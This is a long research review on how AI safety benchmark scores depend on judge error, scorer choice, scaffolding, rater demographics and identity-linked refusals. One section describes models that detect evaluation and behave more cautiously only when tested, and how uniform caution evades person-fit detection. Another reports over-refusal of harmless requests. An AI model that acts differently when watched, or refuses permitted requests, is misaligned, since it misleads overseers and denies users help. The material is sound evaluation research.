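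Policies are easier to compare than languages when the judge scores the same stored responses under both policies. Each model's ability is then the same in both, so the analyst can estimate every item's shift without first finding anchor items. This advantage disappears if the models also read the new policy and behave differently. The two verdicts on a response are closely related. For example, detailed instructions for a weapon will fail under almost any policy. Treating the verdicts as independent would therefore give the wrong standard errors.

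Neither kind of shift can represent a policy change that reverses which response earns the point. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice while still refusing to diagnose. If a benchmark has 100 medical requests, half of them about wellness, a model that refuses everything would score 100% when every request should be refused, but 50% once the wellness requests should be answered. A model that answers everything would rise from 0% to 50%.

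On a reversed item, the chance of passing becomes 1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(−a(θ − b)), so the discrimination is now negative. For a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model of ability 1 used to pass 82% of the time and now passes 18%. Changing the difficulty moves the curve left or right but can't make it slope downwards. The total score used to measure strictness and now rises when a model tells the two kinds of request apart, so the construct has changed.

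A policy that newly permits something does not always reverse an item's scoring key. If the new policy merely stops treating wellness advice as a violation, answers and refusals both pass, so the item no longer distinguishes between the models.

No published study appears to fit such a model to different policy versions of a refusal benchmark, though a limited search of preprints could have missed one. The nearest is *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats versions of a judge's prompt as the items: the original, one with a typing error, one with a changed line break and a paraphrase. These versions test the effect of wording while keeping the standard of judgment the same. Weng and colleagues did vary the standard, but they had one recording per item, and an IRT analysis needs many models' responses to the same prompts. The HarmBench results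 that Stewart and colleagues analysed include such responses, from 81 models on 398 usable items. Scoring them under a second policy would require 32,238 new verdicts from each judge but no new responses from the models.

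## How much do the judge and the test conditions change the score?

Even under a fixed policy, a judge misses some unsafe responses and flags some safe ones. If its error rates are the same for every model, the models' scores move closer together but stay in the same order. If its error rates vary from model to model, two equally safe models can get different scores. Question format and the software around the model also affect scores, and some models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

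### How judge errors enter the score

Let α be the share of a model's responses that are truly unsafe. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. A response can therefore add to the unsafe rate in two ways, and Chouldechova and colleagues add them together:

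expected unsafe rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose that half of the responses from each of two systems are unsafe, so α is 0.5, and that the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The systems are equally unsafe, but B's score is 14 points worse. The judge flags more of B's unsafe responses and more of its safe ones, and these two differences cancel out in the accuracy figure. Testing more prompts would measure the false gap more precisely but not remove it.

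This violates measurement invariance, because the chance that the judge flags an unsafe response depends on which system wrote it. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) that match on total score would miss the violation if the judge were equally strict with B on every prompt.

A judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Maksym Andriushchenko and others, whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's typical safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an unsafe rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. The two judges ranked the models in opposite orders, so either they applied different definitions of harm or at least one of them erred at different rates for the two models.

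Some judges flag too much content and others too little, as *Safety-Flag* (2026) found when it tested language models as content moderators. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless content but missed 54% of harmful content. These error rates barely changed between runs with different random seeds, so rerunning a judge would not reveal its bias.

If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, the expected gap between two models' scores is the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models withstand attempts to get past their safeguards, reports that its panel of judges missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a model that gives unsafe responses 5% of the time would score about 40%, and one that gives them 20% of the time would score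 about 47%. The models would still be in the right order, but the 15-point gap would shrink to about seven, and both scores would be far above the true rates. MLCommons therefore grades each system against a fixed reference scored by the same judges. It warns that some error may remain, because the judges' error rates may vary between systems and kinds of hazard.

### Correcting for the judge

An analyst who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

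α = (observed unsafe rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. For System B, the estimator gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, the correct answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses. The correction assumes the human labels are right.

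The sample needs to include responses from every model the analyst wants to compare, so that the judge's error rates can be estimated separately for each. If the analyst instead pools labelled responses from A and B and uses the average rates for both (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23), the corrected unsafe rates are 38% for A and 62% for B. This correction increases the false gap from 14 points to 23.

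*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models, though on biology questions rather than a safety test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Another method, which used labelled responses from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

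Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR differs between models before applying the same correction to them, but warns that passing this check is not enough. Systems A and B would pass because TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both, even though their individual rates differ. An analyst therefore needs to compare TPR and FPR separately.

Correcting each model's score separately requires many human labels. If a judge wrongly flags about 20% of a model's safe responses, estimating that rate with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 180 human-labelled safe responses from that model. Dividing by 0.60 then turns that three-point error into a five-point error in the corrected score.

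### Prompts that break no rule

A judge can correctly report that a model answered a prompt and still produce a misleading score, because the answer may have been acceptable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Junjie Chu and others had written as violations of companies' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. Many did not appear to violate any policy. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, and another asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

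Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If the judge counts every answer as a violation, a model that answered everything the policy permits and nothing else would therefore get an unsafe rate of at least 20% in this category. Chu and others reported unsafe rates of 80% to 94% in some categories even when they sent the prompts unaltered, which is more likely to reflect the choice of prompts than extreme danger.

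According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of rates is meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence (the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing) and measurement validity (each rate measures its quantity accurately). In one published comparison on a Llama 2 model, two attack methods had success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first rate came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt and the second from a single response. This comparison lacks conceptual coherence, and a perfect judge would not fix that. The comparison of Systems A and B lacks measurement validity instead, because their true rates are comparable but the judge measures them badly.

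### Exchanging prompts and scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the prompts and the scoring each contribute to a benchmark's score. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from major companies' usage policies and split each into its prompts and its scorer (the judge with its instructions, scale and threshold). They then applied every scorer to the responses from every set of prompts, giving 25 combinations.

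The study tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three altered to remove refusals, and six fine-tuned versions, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same response. Differences between scorers therefore cannot come from random variation in the models' answers.

The scorers apply very different standards. On the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, the average unsafe rates were:

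| Scorer | Unsafe rate, same responses |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of analyses that depended on differences between models.

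For each model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much the unsafe rate varied across scorers with the prompts fixed, and across prompts with the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. Scorers made the larger difference for only eight of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.05, so they call the comparison suggestive. The evidence that scorers matter a lot is much stronger than the evidence that they matter more than prompts. The scorer effect is also far larger than the few points that came from rewording a judge's policy. However, the design can't show how much of the scorer effect comes from the judge and how much from the scale or threshold.

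JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most stable results across sets of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.056. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this stability to its strict, explicit threshold, but a scorer that rarely flags anything can't vary much. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which flags nearly everything, is also consistent across prompts, yet it is almost useless for comparing models.

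If scorers differed only in strictness, the models would keep their order. The safest and least safe models mostly did keep their places. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, and two of the models altered to remove refusals were always among the four least safe. In the middle, a finance model moved across nine positions depending on the combination, and two other specialised models moved across six. A single benchmark is therefore enough to identify a model that has lost its refusals, but not to rank models of middling safety.

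### Multitrait-multimethod analysis

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm. They used Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's 1959 test, which measures each of several traits with several methods. They treated the harm categories as the traits and the benchmarks as the methods.

The convergent correlation measures how similarly different benchmarks rank the models on the same category, such as fraud. The discriminant correlation measures how similarly one benchmark ranks them on different categories, such as fraud and privacy. If a fraud score measures something specific to fraud, the convergent correlation should be higher than the discriminant correlation. If it is lower, the score depends more on which benchmark produced it than on the category.

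| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | no |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | no |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | no |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | no |
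| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | no |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | no |

The margins in the first seven rows are too small to interpret. None exceeds 0.03, and with 13 models, a single correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The paper's conclusion that construct validity "holds for concrete harm categories" is therefore too strong. The benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud, but almost as similarly on everything else, which is what a general tendency to refuse would produce. Including three models without working refusals probably strengthened that pattern.

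The failures for hate, political campaigning and privacy are more convincing, with gaps of 0.33 to 0.40. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the "privacy" questions in two benchmarks may be quite different. The benchmarks' scorers also treat borderline responses differently. For a question about how data breaches expose private information, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another therefore needs support from more than one benchmark.

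### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory estimates how much a score would change if the tester had chosen other, equally acceptable conditions. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, the analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. The conditions that could have been different, such as judges or benchmarks, are called facets. The analyst then divides the variation in the scores into parts due to the objects, the facets and their interactions.

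When the objects are models, a facet that raises or lowers every model's score equally does not affect comparisons between them. An interaction does, because it means that some models gain more than others. With benchmarks as the only facet, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × benchmark) / n],

where σ² is a variance and n is the number of benchmarks averaged. A value of 1 means that the differences between models would be the same on any other benchmarks of the same kind, and 0 means that the scores contain no stable differences between models. If the variance between models is 4 and the interaction variance is 16, four benchmarks give G = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. Twelve give 4 / (4 + 1.33) = 0.75.

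The same equation applies to judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments on benchmarks of general answer quality. With one judge, adding prompts cannot raise G above σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × judge)], because more prompts do not correct the judge's bias towards particular models. On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 when the analysis included nine judges and 0.80 when it included only the six current ones. Asking judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of marking each one, raised the ceiling to 0.99. The limit also applies to safety benchmarks, though their ceilings could be higher or lower. Averaging several judges helps only where their biases differ, because it does not remove a misreading they all share.

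### The software around the model

Most safety benchmarks send prompts directly to a model, but products often place the model inside other software, known as a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, one added a second copy of the model as a critic, and one, called map-reduce, split each task into parts and combined the answers. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them), and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

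Across 60,112 scored responses, the step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, but this may not mean the models became less safe, because map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the three multiple-choice benchmarks when it split up the task.

To see how much the format matters, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

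| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias (share unbiased) | 94.3% | 99.2% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. On sycophancy, even the top-ranked model changed with the format, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

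Score changes can also differ widely between models even when the average change is small. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions. The average change across models was only 0.4 points.

Gringras emphasises that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. Most of the 15.1% reflects some benchmarks being harder than others, which does not affect the ranking of models. The more relevant figures for comparing models are 1.5% for differences between models and 1.9% for the interaction between model and benchmark, so the models' relative positions changed between benchmarks by at least as much as the models differed overall.

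Gringras then calculated G for a composite score averaged over the four benchmarks and the four ways of running the models. He used five models, because Gemini 3 Pro had no usable sycophancy results. G was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

Given that interval, the composite could be anything from useless for consistently telling which model is safer to reliable enough for most purposes. The data therefore don't show that composite safety scores are unreliable, but they don't justify basing a release decision on this one. Gringras draws the same conclusion. The estimate also depends heavily on how the analysis is done. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0.00 before Gringras removed faulty records.

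If the estimates are accurate, two models' composite scores must differ by about 13 points for the difference to be likely to hold on other benchmarks of this kind. In the pooled results, Opus 4.6 led the second-highest of the five models by 10 points, and the other four were within four points of one another.

Adding benchmarks would raise G slowly. Gringras projects that it would reach 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. G is low partly because the composite combines bias, sycophancy and over-refusal, which are different constructs, so a low G for the composite does not mean that the individual benchmarks are unreliable.

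### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this with person-fit statistics, which psychometricians use to find examinees who cheated or answered carelessly. These statistics compare a test-taker's passes and failures with the pattern that item response theory (IRT) predicts for someone of that ability.

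Suppose a model's ability gives it a 95%, 80%, 20% and 5% chance of passing four items. Its most likely result is to pass the two easiest items and fail the other two. Passing only the 80% and 5% items would also give it a total of two out of four, but that result is very unlikely.

The statistic l_z puts a number on this. The analyst takes the probability of each actual response, adds up the logarithms, subtracts the expected total and divides by the standard deviation:

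| Pattern | Sum of logarithms | Expected sum | Standard deviation | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the two easiest items | −0.55 | −1.40 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Passes the second-easiest and the hardest | −6.44 | −1.40 | 1.20 | −4.20 |

A very negative l_z means a model's pattern of responses does not fit its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated l_z for 171 ordinary models on 196 HarmBench items and set the threshold so that 10% of these models would be flagged by mistake. They then instructed some models to behave more cautiously because the models were being evaluated. When the extra caution applied to only some items, l_z flagged at least 80% of runs under every version of the instructions.

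When the caution applied to every item, the statistic flagged only 35% of the runs. A model that becomes more cautious on every item produces much the same pattern as a model that really is safer, so its responses fit its new, higher ability. To catch these cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of these runs, and the two checks together flagged 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

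The comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. If the model also recognised the earlier test, both estimates are too high and the comparison shows no change. A change in ability can also have a cause other than test recognition, such as an update to the model.

A flag from the person-fit statistic is also weak evidence. If one model in 20 changed its behaviour selectively and the statistic caught 90% of those models, only about a third of all flags would be correct. The rest would come from ordinary models with unusual patterns, such as a model that handles one kind of request much better than another or one whose style the judge misreads. The experiment also used about ten runs for each combination of instructions and scope, and its models were following instructions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models trained to hide their behaviour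 might be harder to catch.

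## Do demographic groups of raters and users get the same measurement?

Raters' backgrounds may affect how they rate harm, and a model may refuse a request more or less often depending on the group the prompt names or the identity the user states. These effects need separate evidence because differences between raters change the standard of judgment, while differences in refusals are part of the model's behaviour.

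### Stricter raters and less discriminating raters

IRT can describe raters as well as test items. Suppose a rater calls content of severity s harmful with probability σ(a(s − b)). The difficulty b is now the severity at which the rater has an even chance of objecting, and the discrimination a is how sharply the rater separates mild content from severe content. Three groups rating the same content might look like this:

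| Group | Mild (s = 0) | Moderate (s = 1) | Severe (s = 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, a = 1.5, b = 1 | 18% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Stricter, a = 1.5, b = 0 | 50% | 82% | 95% | 76% |
| Less discriminating, a = 0.5, b = 1 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 50% |

The stricter group has a lower difficulty and objects more often than the reference group at every level of severity. The less discriminating group objects to twice as much of the mild content as the reference group and to less of the severe content, but its average objection rate is the same. Comparing averages would therefore reveal the stricter group's difference from the reference group but miss the less discriminating group's.

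### Ratings of the same images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts from 630 people. They recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated how harmful they found an image themselves, and how harmful other people would find it, from 0 to 4. The averages were:

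| Group | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The three age groups gave almost identical scores on both questions. The gaps between other groups are statistically significant but modest. On the personal question, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. A probability of 0.50 would mean no difference.

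The gaps narrow on the second question, about harm to others. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, analysed the images again with 637 raters and found that the two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. For the personal question, each rater judges something different, their own reaction, and an image that demeans Black people may really be more hurtful to a Black viewer. When raters judge harm to others, they all judge nearly the same thing, so the remaining gaps are better evidence that the groups use the scale differently, although the groups could also hold different beliefs about what upsets other people.

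Group membership accounts for little of the disagreement. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Black raters agreed with one another 12% more than with everyone else, and for the other broad groups the difference was between −3% and 6%. Some narrower groups had higher internal agreement, especially Black raters aged 18 to 27, for whom the difference was 39%.

The images were also unusual, because the researchers favoured those on which five raters trained in safety policy had disagreed. For 25% of the images, most of the trained raters chose "safe" but the diverse raters found the image unsafe. The two pools disagreed most about stereotypes. In DICES, an earlier dataset of safety ratings for conversations with AI, the trained raters were stricter than the diverse raters. Replacing trained raters with diverse ones can therefore make a benchmark's labels either stricter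 or more lenient.

### Sensitivity to severity

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, asked how well each group's scores follow severity. They used the same images and 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Since nobody can observe true severity, they compared each group's scores with a reference that labels content safe or unsafe.

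The first measure is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, which is close to discrimination. The second measure checks whether each step up the scale marks a higher chance that the item is unsafe. Suppose one group scores images from 0 to 4, and the reference calls 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the images at each successive score unsafe. The second measure is then 0.67 out of a possible 1. If the shares are 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%, it falls to 0.53, because the group's scores of 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable.

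When trained raters supplied the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups scored similarly to the other groups on the first measure but lowest on the second. They separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as the other groups, but their finer distinctions did not match the trained raters' guidelines. When the rest of the public raters supplied the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures.

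A low value shows that a group's judgments differ from the chosen reference. It is not evidence that the group rates carelessly, because which group scores lowest depends on the reference. Mishra and colleagues say that nobody should use their measures to exclude a group.

The first measure is also an imperfect measure of discrimination because it counts ties as failures. A lenient group that gives most images a 0 will have many ties and a low value, even if its discrimination is normal. Leniency is unlikely to explain the result for Black raters, who gave some of the highest scores.

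Mishra and colleagues also fitted a graded response model, an IRT model for ordered ratings. Its discrimination estimates followed their first measure closely but, for the comments, had almost no correlation with their second. They did not test the groups for DIF. They object that IRT places everyone on one severity scale, so a group with a different view of harm looks like a poor fit to the model.

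### Many-facet Rasch models

For ratings of hate speech, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, write the many-facet Rasch model as

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks category k over the one below it. On the right, θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the difficulty of the survey question, and τ_k is the extra threshold for category k. The rater's severity is α, a misleading name because raters with a higher α are less ready to call a comment hateful. If θ is 1 and δ and τ_k are 0, a rater with α = 0 has odds of 2.7 to 1 of choosing the higher category, and a rater with α = 1 has even odds.

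To test invariance, the analyst checks whether α changes with the group that the comment attacks. Psychometricians call such a change differential rater functioning, the rater equivalent of DIF.

Sachdeva and colleagues ran this test on 50,000 social media comments that about 10,000 people had rated on ten questions about such things as disrespect, insult and calls for violence. They first fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, then compared the results for the 4,276 raters who had rated both kinds. After adjusting for each comment's estimated hatefulness, the typical Black rater's odds of choosing a higher category were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for comments about white people. For the typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

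They then estimated a separate term for every pairing of eight rater groups with eight target groups, using 55,603 ratings. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to see hatred in comments about their own group. Latinx raters were not, despite a large sample. When raters judged comments about other groups, most effects were small and insignificant, so invariance failed mainly when people judged comments about their own group.

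This is good evidence that a comment's rating can depend on who reads it, but the figure for White raters is less informative than the other group's. White raters were in the majority, so their ratings largely determined how hateful each comment appeared to be, which partly explains why their ratio is near 1. The model also has no term for discrimination, so it could not have detected a group that separates mild from severe comments less sharply. *VetScore* (2026), which rates the potential harm of claims about animal health, uses a more flexible version that gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can describe a rater who avoids the middle of the scale as well as one who is strict throughout.

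In a second formal test, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used multi-group factor analysis to compare hate-speech ratings by older and younger people, and by people with different personalities. It reports that strict invariance failed. However, comparing group averages does not require strict invariance, and the study had only 170 raters.

These are the only two formal invariance tests among the studies of human raters covered here, and both concern hate speech written by people. The studies of AI-generated images compare averages, rankings and agreement. *Rating the Raters* formally tested language models as raters and found significant differential functioning in 82 of 126 pairings of a model with a target group.

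### Error to remove, or disagreement about harm

Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another would call an image harmful, and the benchmark labels images by majority vote. If 80% of the raters come from the first group, 38% of all raters call the image harmful and it is labeled safe. If 80% come from the second group, 62% call it harmful and it is labeled unsafe. The benchmark's makers therefore set a standard of harm when they choose the raters, even if they never discuss the raters' backgrounds.

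One approach is to remove the difference. When a written policy defines what is unsafe, raters are supposed to apply it, so their personal strictness is an error, like the bias of an automated judge. Adjusting for strictness also keeps an item's score from depending on which raters saw it. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) describes such an adjustment for the data that Sachdeva and colleagues used. Its creators estimated each rater's strictness and corrected the comments' scores for it, but they also kept the estimates as a record of each rater's perspective, so that a classifier can predict how a stricter or more lenient person would label a comment.

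Others argue that the difference between groups is information about harm. Sachdeva and colleagues reject the term "annotator bias" because hate speech has no agreed correct label for a rater to deviate from. They recommend training majority raters to approach the sensitivity of the groups under attack, who have experience the majority lacks. That may be a sensible policy, but it is a value judgment, because differential functioning can show that two groups apply different standards but not which standard is better.

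*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments differently from other raters in several cases. Classifiers trained on the two groups' labels sometimes outperformed classifiers trained on larger sets of labels from randomly assigned raters, though which classifier performs better again depends on whose labels the researchers use as the answer key.

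The pattern of the ratings can narrow the choice. If two groups rank the content in the same order but one is stricter, a single adjustment will reconcile their ratings, but no adjustment for strictness will do so if they rank it differently. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people label the same 3,000 comments about immigration as racist or not. The strictest flagged 1,575 comments and the most lenient 379. The researchers' model divided the raters into two clusters, each with its own scale of racism, and the two scales correlated at only 0.60. The clusters therefore differed in which comments they considered worse, especially when the language was politically charged, and not just in strictness. Ten raters are too few to connect such clusters with demographic groups.

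Even when groups rank items in the same order, how to treat differences in their scores is debatable. A stricter group may be using the numbers differently, or it may think that people should tolerate less harm. Ratings alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, though asking the raters to explain their scores might.

### What a refusal rate can show

In tests of refusal, the model is the test-taker, and the versions of a prompt that name different groups are the items. It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if it refuses equally often for every group and biased if it does not. Suppose a model receives 100 requests about group A and 100 about group B:

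| Group | Harmful and harmless requests | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | All refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unequal rates, same treatment* | | | | |
| A | 80 and 20 | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| B | 20 and 80 | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| *Equal rates, different treatment* | | | | |
| A | 50 and 50 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 50 and 50 | 60% | 40% | 50% |

In the first pair of rows the model treats both groups alike, and the 48-point gap comes from the mix of requests. In the second pair the overall rates are equal, but people in group B get less protection from harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones.

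Researchers can remove the first problem by writing each prompt once and changing only the name of the group, but the resulting prompts can still differ in harm. A fake news report that blames Jews for the world's conflicts repeats an old conspiracy theory with a violent history, while the same report about Taoists does not. A model that refuses the first more often may be responding to that difference in harm.

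### Requests that name a group

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the largest of these matched experiments. They inserted each of 41 groups into 800 harmful templates, such as requests for essays on why a group is unfit for important jobs, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

Refusal rates differed significantly by nationality, religion and sexual orientation in all three models, and by gender in all but GPT-4o (p = 0.087). Every model refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, and Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least protected.

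With 800 prompts per group and refusal rates near 70%, a gap of about 4.5 points between two groups is statistically significant, so a significant gap can still be small. The chi-square tests also ignored that prompts were matched by template, and comparing each template with itself across groups would have detected smaller gaps. Khorramrouz and Levy sent each prompt only once, but a model's response to the same request can vary. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT five times to make the same change to the same photograph, and GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied. It still refused changes involving the word "gay" more often than those involving "straight".

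Because all 800 templates were harmful, the experiment cannot show whether the most protected groups also face more over-refusal. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A model that reacts this way to the name of a religion will seem to protect that group when tested on harmful prompts, but it will also refuse harmless ones.

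A model's refusal rate can also vary with the demographic group of the person in a picture. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models declined to answer questions about photographs of people. Phi-3.5-Vision declined for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people, and Qwen2-VL for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. The other four models declined at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

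### Users who state an identity

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, changed the user instead of the subject. They took 2,219 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia articles and asked two models to complete them. In some versions the user began by saying he was a White, Black or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others he gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English.

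Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. For Gemma-3-12B, calling the user Black instead of White raised the estimated refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points, and calling him Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points. The comparison is well controlled because only one word of the biography changed.

It is less clear that the refusal count measures safety. Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 responses as refusals, but only 38 were explicit, and the White user received the most of those, 15. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. The Black user received 630 of the evasions. Gemma did treat him differently, but mostly by failing to complete the task rather than by citing a safety rule.

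The paper also concludes that dialect works like a "jailbreak" that switches off the model's caution. Its counts give little support for this for African American English, which drew 116 evasions, compared with 95 for standard English without a biography. Most of the fall in refusals therefore came from leaving out the biography. Singaporean English did draw fewer evasions, with 16.

Haq and Saldías gave each prompt its own baseline in their statistical model, which is similar to an item's difficulty in IRT. But only one model refused anything, which is too few for a formal test of invariance. Khorramrouz and Levy had three models and compared refusal rates. These studies' evidence on named groups and stated identities therefore comes from comparisons of rates, some of them carefully matched, rather than from tests for DIF.

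In other experiments, the model itself plays a person, and these need particular care. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered a survey on abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 8% to 10% of them in each run, and no other model refused. It refused for 8.1% of White characters and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". The association with race was fairly strong (Cramér's V of 0.42, where 0 is none and 1 is complete), but the overall refusal rate was so low that the "Other" group can have included at most about one in seven of the 627 characters. Some refusals mentioned that the character was a minor. In those cases the identity changed the request itself, so a different response may be correct.

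Identity is also rarely the biggest influence on refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 15 identities and found that the choice of model had the largest effect on wrongful refusals, followed by the task and then the identity. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that descriptions with nearly the same meaning could produce different refusal rates. A gap between two identities is therefore convincing only if it is larger than the gap between two descriptions of the same identity. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) used five descriptions of each kind of user and still found that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the user's stated ethnicity. Haq and Saldías used a single biography for each identity, so some of their 7.5-point gap may come from the wording.

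## What can item difficulty show about a saturated benchmark?

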